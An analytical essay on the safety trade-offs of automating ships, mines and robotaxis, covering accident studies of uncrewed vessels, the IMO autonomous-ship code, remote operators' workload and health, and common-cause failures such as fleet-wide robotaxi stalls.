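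Business jets offer some evidence from real operations. For about 40 years, the FAA exempted certain Cessna Citation jets from the requirement for a second pilot. It withdrew the exemption in September 2026, affecting roughly 1,250 aircraft, according to *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500* (Comoglio, 2026). The German article *FAA verwirft Sonderregelung für Citation-Jets* (2026) cites widespread breaches of the exemption's conditions and fatal accidents as the background. Without data on the hours flown by one-pilot and two-pilot crews, those accidents can't show how much a second pilot improves safety. The breaches still matter because the FAA had allowed a single pilot on the assumption that operators would meet certain conditions, and many did not, much as some coal miners hid their proximity detectors inside the machine.

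## What is lost when a ship has no crew?

A cargo ship carries few people besides its crew, so taking the crew off removes almost everyone who could die on board. That is a much larger gain than taking one pilot off an airliner. But a ship can be days from the nearest help, and its crew also makes repairs, fights fires and sometimes rescues people from other ships.

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that regulates shipping, describes levels of autonomy ranging from automated ships with a crew still on board, through remotely controlled ships with or without a crew, to ships that make all their own decisions (IMO, 2026). A ship can switch between these levels during one voyage. In a common plan, the ship crosses the ocean with nobody on board, alerts a control centre on shore when it needs help, and takes on a crew before it enters port.

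### One hundred accidents, two questions

In *Towards the assessment of potential impact of unmanned vessels on maritime transportation*, Wróbel, Montewka and Kujala (2017) reviewed 100 official accident reports. For each accident, they assessed whether it would have been more or less likely if the ship had had no crew and, if it had happened anyway, whether the consequences would have been worse or milder. The accidents involved 119 ships, killed 63 people and injured 28.

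To answer the first question, they sorted the causes of each accident into standard categories and judged how removing the crew would affect each one. They counted badly planned routes in favour of the uncrewed ship, because both software and shore staff can check the plan, but counted hardware faults against it, because nobody on board can adjust or repair the equipment. They assumed that the ship's systems would handle most conditions properly and detect when they needed help, which they admit is somewhat idealistic.

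For the second question, they rated an accident as worse without a crew if people had done something hard to do from shore, such as entering a closed space, rearranging pipes or picking up survivors. They rated it as milder if someone had died or been badly hurt, or if people had been in the way. For example, a crew can't flood a burning hold with carbon dioxide while one of them is missing.

One of the cases is a fire on the container ship *Charlotte Maersk* in July 2010. Three hours out of Port Klang in Malaysia, the crew saw smoke rising from the front of the ship. A chemical had probably exploded in the heat, although its container was stowed according to the rules of the time. The crew rigged hoses, cooled the most vital spots, released carbon dioxide into the holds below and opened containers to put out small fires. With help from other ships and a firefighting aircraft, they had the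 fire under control after 24 hours. About 160 containers were lost, and one crew member suffered smoke inhalation. Wróbel and colleagues judged that the explosion would have been just as likely without a crew, but that fighting the fire remotely would have been nearly impossible.

The table gives the results for all 100 accidents. The last two columns are a tally of the case descriptions. A grounding or collision counts as "worse" if a ship needed outside help or one ship had to rescue the other's crew.

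| Accident | Cases | Less likely without a crew | More likely | Worse if it happened | Milder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding | 33 | 24 | 2 | 18 | 1 |
| Fire or explosion | 24 | 6 | 7 | 16 | 5 |
| Collision | 19 | 16 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| Flooding | 9 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| Loss of stability, structure or buoyancy | 11 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Damage to cargo | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | **100** | **47** | **16** | **51** | **12** |

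Wróbel and colleagues conclude that uncrewed ships would have fewer collisions and groundings, but that other accidents, particularly fires and structural failures, could have much worse consequences. The counts support the second conclusion for fires but not for structural failures. Most of the 11 structural failures counted would have had the same or milder consequences without a crew. Some of those ships were lost so quickly that no crew could have saved them.

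In some of the cases, people on board noticed the problem themselves. In one, the crew dealt with a cargo leak only because somebody smelled it. In some of the floods, the crew found the water after every sensor had missed it.

These are judgements about ships that did not exist, and Wróbel and colleagues consider only about 30% of them fairly certain. They also acknowledge that their rules made it easier to rate an accident as worse than to rate it as milder. More importantly, the table gives a burnt cargo the same weight as a drowned crew. The 51 "worse" cases mostly mean more damage to ships and cargo, and the uncrewed ships could easily have fewer deaths overall.

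### The accidents that crews prevented

Accident reports cover only the cases in which the crew failed to prevent an accident. Wróbel and colleagues point out that they could not assess how often crews prevent accidents.

Leaving out the accidents that crews prevent can make a crewless fleet look safer when it is more dangerous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fleet has 1,000 dangerous incidents a year. Crews cause 400 of them and stop 980 of them, which leaves 20 accidents. Without crews, 600 incidents remain. If automatic systems and shore staff stop 95% of those, the fleet has 30 accidents, 50% more than before. They would have to stop nearly 97% to match the crews. Someone who reads only the 20 accident reports will see plenty of human error but won't see the 980 incidents that crews stopped.

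Shipping companies have to record near misses, but they rarely let outsiders see the records. Stig Eriksen of the University of Southern Denmark persuaded one company to give him access, and analysed 481 near misses that could have become accidents if nobody had intervened. He presented the study at the 19th COMPIT conference on computing in the maritime industries and summarised it in the shipping magazine Hansa.

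People on board discovered 87% of the near misses. Eriksen attributed 38% to human error, well below the 75% to 96% often quoted for accidents. For almost half of the near misses involving fire or flooding, he judged that an uncrewed ship would have been less likely to stop the incident. For nearly all of those involving navigation, he judged it equally likely to.

The 87% does not mean that an uncrewed ship would miss 87% of its problems. Crews write the reports, so a pump that switches itself off before it overheats may never appear in one, and designers would add sensors where people used to look. Crews may also be reluctant to report their own mistakes, which would lower the 38%. Near-miss reports have the opposite bias to accident reports, because they include only the incidents that somebody or something stopped. To estimate the effect of removing crews, researchers would need both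 kinds of report from the same ships, and the number of days each ship spent at sea.

Eriksen's study also raises a problem with the plan to remove the crew only for the ocean crossing, because only 8% of the navigation near misses happened in the open sea. In the accident reports that Wróbel and colleagues studied, 3 of the 52 groundings and collisions happened on the ocean, compared with 11 of the 24 fires. Their large reduction in collisions and groundings therefore depends on software taking over in coastal waters as well. A ship that sails without a crew only on the ocean would avoid few collisions and would have nobody aboard to fight a fire where help is furthest away.

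### How many seafarers would it save?

The gain in lives is easier to estimate. In *The Impact of Autonomous Ships on Safety at Sea*, De Vos, Hekkenberg and Valdez Banda (2021) used a commercial database to study serious accidents involving cargo, fishing and service vessels, such as tugs, from 2000 to 2018. They left out passenger ships. The 14,887 accidents they found killed 3,306 people, or 174 a year. Except in fires and explosions, most of the victims were on ships that were lost.

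They then compared two kinds of automation. In the first, the crew leaves and the ship has as many accidents as before. In the second, the crew stays and software prevents every collision and grounding, which is the most that automatic navigation could achieve.

| Ships automated | Lives saved per year, no crew and the same accidents | Lives saved per year, crew on board and no collisions or groundings |
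|---|---|---|
| Cargo ships under 120 m | 83 | 22 |
| All cargo ships | 121 | 27 |

Taking the crew off ships would save more than three times as many lives as perfect navigation, because most seafarers who die in ship accidents die in ones that better navigation wouldn't prevent, such as when a ship founders in heavy weather. Small cargo ships make up 23% of the vessels studied but account for nearly half of the deaths, so they are the best place to start.

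The estimates leave out non-fatal injuries, for which de Vos and colleagues lacked good data, and workplace accidents such as falls overboard. Workplace accidents caused 308 of 696 deaths at sea in European figures for 2011 to 2018, so the full gain could be much larger than 121 lives a year. Some of the work that leads to these accidents would continue, though, since people will still moor, load and repair ships.

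Nobody on board can die when a ship without people burns or sinks, however often that happens. If all cargo ships sailed without crews, total deaths would rise only if deaths among everyone else increased by more than 121 a year. Fishing and service vessels had about 53 deaths a year from all kinds of serious accident, so collisions with cargo ships would have to become far more common or more deadly to cancel the gain. But a single collision with a crowded ferry could kill more than 121 people. Removing crews would also save fewer lives if cargo ships still took them on near the coast, where most collisions and groundings happen.

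### Trading the gain for a weaker hull

Designers could use up part of this gain. Watertight walls divide a ship's hull into compartments, so that a hole in one does not sink the ship. The main treaty on ship safety, the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), sets a minimum score for how well a cargo ship of 80 metres or more survives a collision:

survival index = the sum, over every possible pattern of flooding, of (chance of that pattern × chance that the ship survives it)

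Suppose that half of all collisions flood only a ballast tank, and the ship survives 80% of those. Another 30% flood the engine room, and the ship survives 15% of those. The remaining 20% breach the cargo hold and always sink the ship. The index is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.445, so the ship would sink in 55.5% of collisions.

In *Damage stability requirements for autonomous ships based on equivalent safety*, De Vos, Hekkenberg and Koelman (2020) asked how far this index could fall if the ship had no crew. They took "equivalent safety" to mean that the expected loss per collision, in euros, stays the same. They included the ship, its cargo, repairs, wreck removal and clean-up in that loss, and valued each death at €6.25 million. Past collisions of general cargo ships had killed an average of 0.31 people each, so deaths added about €1.9 million per collision.

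The smallest of the three ships was 90 metres long, had a crew of 10 and scored 0.445 on the real index. The middle column below shows what happens if the crew leaves and the hull stays the same.

| Expected loss per collision (rounded) | With crew | No crew, same hull | No crew, weaker hull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths of crew | €1.9 million | 0 | 0 |
| Sinking of the ship | €13.5 million | €13.5 million | €15.5 million |
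| Other damage | €0.4 million | €0.4 million | €0.4 million |
| **Total** | **€15.9 million** | **€13.9 million** | **€15.9 million** |
| Chance of sinking | 55.5% | 55.5% | 63.8% |

With the weaker hull, the total returns to its original level. The index has fallen to 0.362, and the ship could carry about nine more containers. The index could fall by 0.061 for a 107-metre ship but only by 0.028 for a 152-metre ship, because the crew's lives are a smaller part of the total on larger ships.

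The sinking probabilities are too high in absolute terms. Only 77 of 680 recorded collisions of general cargo ships, about 11%, led to the loss of the ship. If the weaker hull raised that rate by the same proportion, it would be about 13%.

De Vos and colleagues also tested the assumption that crews die only when the ship sinks, and found that the index could then fall to 0.038, meaning the ship would sink in 96% of collisions. This result is not credible, because the calculation multiplies the deaths per actual sinking by the model's inflated chance of sinking. That implies about 1.5 deaths per collision, five times the recorded number. Still, the result shows how much regulators could loosen a safety rule if they accepted this principle and a poor estimate of the deaths avoided.

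The calculation includes only the lives of people on board. De Vos and colleagues note that SOLAS also protects people on nearby ships, but they don't quantify the risk to them. The shipowner would turn a safety gain into more output, like the coal mines that used remote control to make deeper cuts. Removing the crew but keeping the same hull would instead save the seafarers without making the ship more likely to sink.

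### Who deals with the damage?

When a ship sinks, some of the harm falls on the coast. In the model, a sinking of the 90-metre ship costs about €24 million, of which €14 million is for removing the wreck and cleaning up fuel. The owner or an insurer may pay that bill, but fishing communities and wildlife live with the pollution until somebody cleans it up. The calculation treats €1 million of extra clean-up as cancelling out €1 million of avoided seafarer deaths, even though the spill affects coastal communities rather than seafarers.

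In 18 of the 33 groundings that Wróbel and colleagues studied, the ship needed help from shore and its own crew took part in the operation. Salvors who reach an uncrewed ship will have nobody on board to tell them which tanks are leaking or which valves still work. They may have to enter damaged spaces to find out, which would transfer risk from seafarers to salvors. But nobody will need to fly a helicopter into a storm to rescue a crew, and the salvors can sometimes wait for better weather. The 63 deaths in the accident reports include rescuers, so the count should also include rescuers' lives saved in these ways.

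People on other vessels lose a possible rescuer. In one of the collisions, a crew had to abandon ship, and Wróbel and colleagues doubt that an uncrewed ship could have picked them up. They suggest that uncrewed ships may need to serve as lifeboats, which is another reason to keep the stronger hull. They expect the problem to be permanent because ferries, yachts and fishing boats will always carry people. There seems to be no estimate of how many lives passing cargo ships save each year, so a risk table can only list lost rescues without a number.

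### What the IMO's code asks for

The IMO adopted a voluntary code for autonomous cargo ships at a meeting from 13 to 22 May 2026, and the code took effect on 1 July. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), governments expect to adopt a binding version by 1 July 2030, which would enter into force on 1 January 2032. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* records that several delegations called that timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036.

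The general standard in IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) is that ships should be as safe, secure and clean as is "expected of a conventional ship". In its first press release, the IMO had promised "equivalent" standards. Neither wording makes clear whether the absence of risk to a crew may offset a higher risk to outsiders.

Under the Code, autonomous ships should still meet all the relevant SOLAS requirements for structure and watertight compartments, so having no crew does not automatically exempt them. They should also have a system that monitors stability and reports any flooding. However, the Code lets a ship's flag state, the country where it is registered, approve deviations from existing rules if the applicant can justify them as equivalent. An owner could try to argue for a weaker hull that way.

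Under the Code, a ship should be able to detect, confirm and locate a fire, with separate equipment for detection and confirmation. Staff on shore should be able to control the extinguishing systems and track the fire's growth. A fire in one compartment should not cause loss of control, although the ship may switch to a planned emergency mode, called a fallback state, if that compartment contains control equipment. These measures would help with many fires, but the Code doesn't specify a replacement for a crew that opens containers and puts out what is burning inside. Outside firefighters may end up doing that work, and the Code does include information and communication links for them.

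The duty to help people in distress remains with the ship's master, who may be on shore. Each ship should have a rescue plan, equipment that works without a crew, and a safe place for survivors with a link to the control centre. These may work well for someone who can climb a ladder, but someone unconscious in the water needs another ship or a machine that can lift them out. For salvage, every autonomous ship should carry the emergency towing gear that SOLAS prescribes, and shore staff or the ship itself should be able to deploy it if there is no other quick way.

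Remote control centres need a certificate for each ship they operate. Their operators should be at least as qualified as international rules require seafarers to be. If a centre approved for one ship adds a second, its approval may need to be reviewed, partly because of the operators' workload. One human master is responsible for a ship at any moment, and has to be on board if anyone else is. Only one location may control a ship at a time, and a failure at the centre should not leave the ship unsafe.

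The Code's chapter on risk assessment covers risks to "persons on board, the environment, and the safety of" the ship. On an uncrewed ship, the first group is empty. Other chapters call for designs that protect human life and other ships, including when the ship is in a fallback state. But a company could fully comply with the risk chapter and never estimate the danger to a fishing crew or a salvage team. The IMO could correct this before the Code becomes binding by adding people on other vessels, rescuers and salvors to the chapter's list.

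## What risks fall on the people who supervise from a distance?

Remote operators are too far from the machines to be hurt by them, but the job can make them ill, and an overloaded or misinformed operator can cause an accident that injures someone else. People often confuse these two risks because long shifts and understaffing contribute to both. A risk table should count an operator's migraines as harm to operators, but a collision that a tired operator causes as harm to the people in the other vehicle.

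### Inside the mine control room

Over six years of research for *Skills development and training of future workers in mining automation control rooms* (2021), Chirgwin observed seven control rooms at four mining companies in Australia and interviewed 50 controllers, some of whom ran crewed fleets and others driverless ones. She also worked as a controller for five months.

Shifts lasted 12 hours and often ran over. Controllers commonly went up to six hours without a break, even to use the toilet, because nobody was free to replace them. Several fell asleep at their desks. Some who had worked with both kinds of fleet had expected automation to make the job easier, but said it had increased their workload. Companies added a new role, the "builder", who helps maintain the digital map and takes some of the radio calls. Even so, controllers were responsible for 52 of the 232 tasks that Chirgwin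 listed, three times as many as anyone else.

Of the 50 controllers, 38 reported health problems, including headaches, poor sleep, weight gain and diabetes. The study had no comparison group, and truck drivers on 12-hour shifts may well have similar complaints. Chirgwin says that her study doesn't show a direct link between the work and these problems, and that her closeness to the job could have biased her. Controllers of crewed fleets also called their workload high, so part of the burden existed before automation. The evidence that automation added to it comes from the memories of several people who had done both jobs.

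The often-quoted figure of 25 trucks per controller is weaker still, because it comes from one controller whom Todd Pascoe interviewed for his doctoral thesis, *An Evaluation of Driverless Haul Truck Incidents on a Mine Site* (2020). Burgess-Limerick and colleagues quote the controller as saying that 40 truck drivers used to think for themselves, whereas one controller, with one builder, now looks after 25 trucks on average, and that the work is "relentless". This plausibly describes one mine, but it isn't an industry average.

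Burgess-Limerick and colleagues also say that driverless fleets have grown faster than the supply of trained controllers. Existing controllers are overworked and burn out, which makes the shortage worse, and the shortage makes it hard to release anyone for training.

### Do drone crews fare worse than other pilots?

The best data on remote operators' mental health come from the US Air Force, whose drone crews take part in distant wars from bases at home. In a 2013 study in the Armed Forces Health Surveillance Center's *Medical Surveillance Monthly Report*, Jean Otto and Bryant Webber compared the medical records, from 2003 to 2011, of 709 drone pilots and 5,256 pilots of crewed aircraft who had deployed to Iraq or Afghanistan. The drone pilots had 25.0 new mental health diagnoses or counselling cases per 1,000 person-years, and the other pilots had 15.9.

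However, the drone pilots had served longer, had deployed more often and were more likely to have had earlier mental health problems (27% against 16%). After adjusting for these differences and for age, Otto and Webber found a rate only 1.1 times as high, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.9 to 1.5. This range includes both no difference and a rate 50% higher. Most of the drone pilots had previously flown crewed aircraft on deployment, so the study provides little evidence about people who have only flown drones.

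In Air Force records up to June 2019, the adjusted rate of mental and behavioural health problems among 2,687 drone pilots was 56% lower than in non-flying Air Force jobs. The rate for pilots of crewed aircraft was 69% lower than in those jobs. The drone pilots' rate was therefore about 40% higher than the other pilots', although the adjustment did not account for earlier mental health problems. Other drone crew members, such as camera operators, had about the same overall rate as the rest of the Air Force but 32% more diagnoses of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD).

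Low rates among pilots may partly reflect unreported symptoms, because a pilot with a diagnosis has to stop flying, typically for six months to a year. In *Eye in the sky*, a review of this research, Wallace and Costello report that military personnel are two to four times as likely to admit symptoms in an anonymous survey as in a screening that identifies them.

The Air Force has run such surveys. Chappelle, McDonald and colleagues repeated a 2010 survey of drone crews in 2012 and reported the results in *Symptoms of Psychological Distress and Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder* (2014). The table combines their results with those for the 2010 comparison group that Wallace and Costello describe.

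| Group | High distress | High level of PTSD symptoms |
|---|---|---|
| Drone crews, 2010 (670 people) | 20% | 5% |
| Non-combatant airmen, 2010 | 11% | 2% |
| Drone crews, 2012 (1,094 people) | 11% | 2% |

By 2012 the drone crews' results were similar to those of non-combatant airmen in 2010, and their PTSD rate was far below the 12% to 17% estimated for soldiers returning from Iraq and Afghanistan. Between the two surveys, the Air Force had assigned psychologists to drone units and made some shift rotas more predictable. These changes may have helped, but the improvement could also reflect differences in who responded and how, since the first survey was on paper and the second online, and only 39% and 49% of crew members responded. PTSD is also more common among crews who have witnessed traumatic events. *Combat and operational risk factors for post-traumatic stress disorder symptom criteria*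 (2019) reports that about 6% of 715 people who had witnessed at least one such event through their screens met the criteria for PTSD.

In both surveys, crews named understaffing, rotating shifts and long hours, but not combat, as their main sources of stress. People who worked more than 50 hours a week were about twice as likely to report high distress. This matters for civilian work because someone who inspects power lines by drone may well work nights in an understaffed control room, even though the job involves no combat.

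### Twenty-five machines and one controller

Overload becomes a danger to other people when a controller has to rush or leave a problem waiting. Suppose that one controller looks after 25 machines, and each needs four minutes of help every two hours. (The times are invented.)

25 machines × 0.5 requests an hour × 4 minutes = 50 minutes of work in every hour

That leaves ten minutes an hour for everything else, including radio calls and toilet breaks. Suppose a network outage stops ten machines at once. They need 40 minutes of help between them, so the last one waits 36 minutes before the controller starts on it. By then, about six of the other machines will also have stopped and need help. At these average rates, the controller would take more than two hours to catch up.

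With 20 machines, routine help would take 40 minutes of each hour, and the controller would catch up in less than an hour and a half. With 30 machines, it would fill the whole hour, and the controller would never catch up. A company that sets staffing by the average hour will therefore have too few controllers when something goes wrong.

During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo robotaxis sent remote staff requests to confirm what to do at traffic lights that had gone dark. The requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and some cars stood in the road until they got a reply.

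### Mistakes made from a distance

A controller with plenty of time can still have the wrong information. In May 2018, control room staff at a Western Australian mine made an error when updating the virtual boundary for a driverless drill rig. The rig drove past a row of cones into an area where a crewed drill was working. According to Burgess-Limerick and colleagues, workers nearby saw it and called the control room, and the rig stopped about 15 metres from the crewed drill.

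In Australia in 2019, a trainee under instruction was supervising three partly automated bulldozers, each with four cameras, when one collided with an excavator that had an operator on board. Once the trainee had guided a dozer through its first push, the dozer could make up to 12 passes by itself before an operator had to reconnect. The excavator had been clearing loose rock behind the dozers and had reached the end of one dozer's lane. A rule barred crewed machines from active lanes, but the dozer could keep working without anyone watching it.

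People who supervise from a distance also lose information that nobody had recognised as information. A controller learns that a road is wet only if somebody in the mine reports it. At one underground mine, operators of driverless loaders could not see the road well enough to prevent the tyres from slipping, so the mine fitted another camera. The operators also lacked the machine's sounds and vibrations, which a camera does not replace.

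### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable. But designers still leave people the parts they could not work out how to automate, which are often the hardest. The operator now mostly watches, and takes over when something has gone wrong.

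Bainbridge cited evidence that after about half an hour, people can no longer keep their attention on a display where very little happens. Operators also lose skills they don't use, and handling a fault takes more skill than normal running. The first operators of an automated plant can draw on years of manual work, but their successors will not have that experience. So operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they get the least experience on the job.

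Mines fit only part of this description. Pascoe (2023) found that haul truck automation left people with tasks such as building the virtual mine, clearing objects that had stopped a truck, and calling trucks in to be loaded. These tasks come up constantly, so a mine controller is more likely to be overloaded than bored. Boredom is a bigger risk for someone watching a ship cross an empty ocean. Both could lose their manual skills.

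### How long does it take to take over?

In a 2017 driving simulator study, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 drivers to take back control of an automated car travelling at about 70 miles per hour in non-emergency conditions. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, enough time for the car to travel about 60 to 800 metres.

These drivers were already sitting in the car, facing the road. A remote operator with several vehicles also has to work out which one needs help and where it is, and the video arrives late. The experiment therefore can't provide a takeover time for remote control, but there is little reason to expect remote operators to be faster. Thirty specialists discussed the problem at a 2022 workshop in Dublin, summarised by Thieme, Ramos and colleagues (2023) in *Proceedings of the 3rd International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety*. They thought that operators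 often have too little time to react when a system hands over control, and that operators on shore may miss what they would have sensed aboard a ship. This is expert opinion rather than measurement, but it is consistent with the simulator results.

A design that needs a person to respond within seconds is therefore hard to defend. It is safer for the machine to reach a safe state by itself, if one exists, and then ask for help.

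### Advice instead of steering

Robotaxi companies mostly say that their remote staff advise the cars but do not steer them. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that Waymo's staff work this way. Waymo had about 70 of these staff on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 (Waymo, 2026). Its fleet was then roughly 3,000 cars, or about 40 for each person on duty, although not every car would have been on the road at once.

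The typical one-way delay between car and staff is 150 milliseconds for centres in the United States and 250 for those abroad, which are in the Philippines. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 7 metres while a signal goes to the Philippines and back. That delay would seriously handicap someone steering the car, but it hardly matters when staff are telling a stopped car whether a road is closed.

A few American staff can also prompt a stopped car to move out of a traffic lane at 2 miles per hour. As of February 2026, they had done this only in training. This is a clear case of Bainbridge's problem, because the first person to do it for real will have practiced it only in exercises.

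Bad advice can still cause an accident. In 2026 the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey questioned seven companies about their remote staff. All seven said their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Aurora, which makes driverless trucks, replied in a letter published by Markey's office that its trucks act on a suggestion only if they can find a safe way to do so. The office doubts the companies' claim in light of a federal investigation into an incident with a Waymo car. It also found that delays differed between companies, which suggests that each decides for itself how much delay is safe.

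There seems to be no published study of the health of robotaxi support staff. If the Air Force surveys are a guide, shift patterns will matter a great deal. Centres in distant time zones could help, because daytime in Manila covers the evening and much of the night in California. But if a company uses the Philippine centres to cover the American daytime, their staff will work at night.

### Who gets the blame

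When an automated system fails, the nearest person may take the blame despite having had little control over it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". In her account, the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and its maker, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside. Her case studies, which include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, show how this can happen but not how often it does.

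The death of a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 is a more complicated example. An Uber test car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before hitting her, but did not predict her path correctly or slow down in time. The operator in the driver's seat was looking at her phone. Prosecutors decided Uber was not criminally liable and charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She had some control, since an attentive driver could probably have avoided the crash. But Uber's safety system relied on one person staying alert for hours while the car drove itself, which Bainbridge had warned against 35 years earlier.

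Prosecution or dismissal harms the operator and should be counted. Blame can also leave other people in danger. If the mine with the wrong drill boundary had only disciplined the person who made the error, the next person could have made it too. The IMO's code makes one human master responsible for each autonomous ship. This makes it clear who is in charge, but it is fair only if the master has the information and the time to act on it.

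### What operators gain

Moving from a cab to a control room greatly reduces the physical risks for most people, who no longer face collisions, dust and vibration. Drill operators at the Los Bronces copper mine in Chile used to work in the noise and cold, close to high rock walls, and now do the job from an operations centre. According to MINE, many of the people who once drove trucks or ran drills at Western Australia's Boddington gold mine now oversee the machines from a control room elsewhere.

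Controllers in city centres can also live at home instead of in a mining camp, and Chirgwin found that their breaks seemed to improve. But many now drove for more than 30 minutes each way, whereas the camp had been a few minutes from the control room. If a controller drives 30 km each way for 180 shifts a year, the risk that somebody dies is about 1 in 18,000 a year, based on Australia's rate of about five road deaths per billion vehicle-kilometres. That is not far below the 1 in 14,564 annual risk of death in British mining and quarrying in 1999/2000, and a driver who has just worked 12 hours is probably more dangerous than average. The count should subtract any driving the controller used to do, such as trips to the airport to fly to the mine.

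Far fewer people bear the new burdens than escape the old ones. If a controller and a builder replace 25 drivers on each shift, the workers as a group would be worse off only if the harm to each of those two were more than 12 times the average driver's gain. Nothing in the interviews suggests harm on that scale. The harm would also be fairly cheap to reduce, because a mine that no longer pays 25 drivers a shift can afford another controller, so that everyone in the control room gets a break.

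## Can many separate accidents become one large failure?

An overworked controller can delay help to every machine in a fleet at once. The machines usually also share things such as software, a map, a wireless network and satellite signals, and a fault in any of these could make many machines fail together (a common-cause failure). The average accident rate does not show this danger.

### The same average with a different pattern

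Suppose a fleet has 1,000 machines, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing dangerously on a given day. On average, the fleet would have one dangerous failure every ten days. If the failures are independent, five or more machines would fail on the same day only about once in 36,000 years.

Now suppose a tenth of each machine's chance of failing comes from a cause that affects the whole fleet, such as a bad software release.

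separate failures: 1,000 × 0.00009 = 0.09 a day

shared failures: 1,000 × 0.00001 = 0.01 a day

The total is still 0.1 a day. But the shared cause occurs on one day in 100,000, so all 1,000 machines fail together about once in 274 years. The fleet has a 96% chance of going any ten years without such a failure.

Engineers call the shared fraction the beta factor:

beta = rate of failures from shared causes ÷ rate of all failures

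The beta factor here is 10%. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, credit the idea to K. N. Fleming in 1975. Engineers mostly use it to check how much a backup helps. If a brake fails one time in 100, adding a second, independent brake makes total brake failure 100 times rarer. With a beta factor of 10%, total failure is only about nine times rarer.

Estimating beta is harder than using it. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety equipment, has a checklist of 37 questions on matters such as physical separation, complexity and staff training, and the answers give a value between 0.5% and 10%. Rausand and Lundteigen report complaints that its scores seem arbitrary. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) adapts the approach to software in control systems, where identical copies contain identical faults. There seems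 to be no published beta factor for a driverless fleet, so the 10% in this example is an assumption.

The basic model also assumes that a shared cause disables every machine, which is probably too pessimistic for a large fleet. A later model allows a shock to disable only some of them. If each shock stopped a tenth of the fleet, 100 machines would fail together about once in 27 years, with the same average.

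### Plotting frequency against deaths

Risk analysts show this kind of difference on an FN-curve, which plots how often accidents kill N or more people against N. If one dangerous failure in 100 kills someone, a failure of the whole fleet kills ten people.

| | All failures separate | A tenth from a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents that kill at least one person | Once in 2.7 years | Once in 3.0 years |
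| Accidents that kill ten people | Practically never | Once in 274 years |
| Expected deaths per year | 0.365 | 0.365 |

The shared cause lowers the left end of the curve slightly and adds a long tail on the right. For a major industrial site, HSE proposes treating an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it is expected more than once in 5,000 years. If the example fleet grew to 5,000 machines, a shared failure would kill 50 people and still happen once in 274 years, about 18 times as often as the limit allows. HSE based the limit on a group of industrial installations on the Thames, so it is only a rough guide for a fleet spread over many roads or mines.

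People disagree, even within HSE, about whether a death in a large accident should count for more than a death in a small one. *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, HSE's since-withdrawn guidance for chemical sites, preferred to use expected deaths without giving large accidents extra weight, because research had questioned that weighting.

The choice matters less if automation also makes accidents rarer. Suppose the crewed fleet's failures are all separate, and the driverless fleet has half the failure rate and a beta factor of 10%. Expected deaths fall from 0.365 a year to about 0.18. Each death in a fleet-wide failure would have to count 11 times as much as any other death to cancel that gain.

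### A shared fault without a shared moment

Machines running identical software fail together only if they meet the same trigger at the same time. In June 2026 Waymo recalled almost its whole robotaxi fleet because some cars had driven past closed ramps into construction zones (Miller 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). Every car presumably had the fault, but it appeared only when a car came to a closed ramp, so the failures happened one by one. Such failures are still a serious hazard for road workers, but the time between them gives the company a chance to notice a pattern and act.

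A power cut, network outage or faulty update affects many machines within minutes, so most of the fleet may have stopped before anyone notices a pattern.

### Robotaxis that stopped together

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and left many traffic lights dark. Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator that its cars, which treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, had no notable trouble for the first few hours. Around 5 p.m., requests to remote staff began to back up, which left some cars waiting, and Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

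Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which, by the regulator's definition, the car could not proceed without help. Over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Some stops had ordinary causes such as congestion, so the total overstates the effect of the dark signals. The cars also got through about 7,000 dark signals, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025).

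The city's transport planning agency, SFCTA, reports that staff or emergency crews had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. It also says that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that is evidently the number of stops, not the number of cars. At least three cars obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the power cut. There seems to be no public report that anyone was hurt as a result, but a 40-minute delay could easily kill a patient. An accident record for the cars would not include such a death, because no car would have hit anyone.

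In a more sudden failure on 31 March 2026, at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in the road in Wuhan, central China, which the police blamed on a "system failure", according to GDN Online. Some stopped on elevated roads and trapped passengers for up to two hours (Gioino, 2026, in Fortune). The doors would open, but some passengers did not want to step out into heavy traffic. The police reported no injuries, but *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) describes videos of other vehicles running into the back of stopped robotaxis, so the lack of injuries may be partly luck. By late July, neither Baidu nor the government had published the cause (*China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze*, The Star, 2026), so other operators cannot check whether their fleets have the same weakness.

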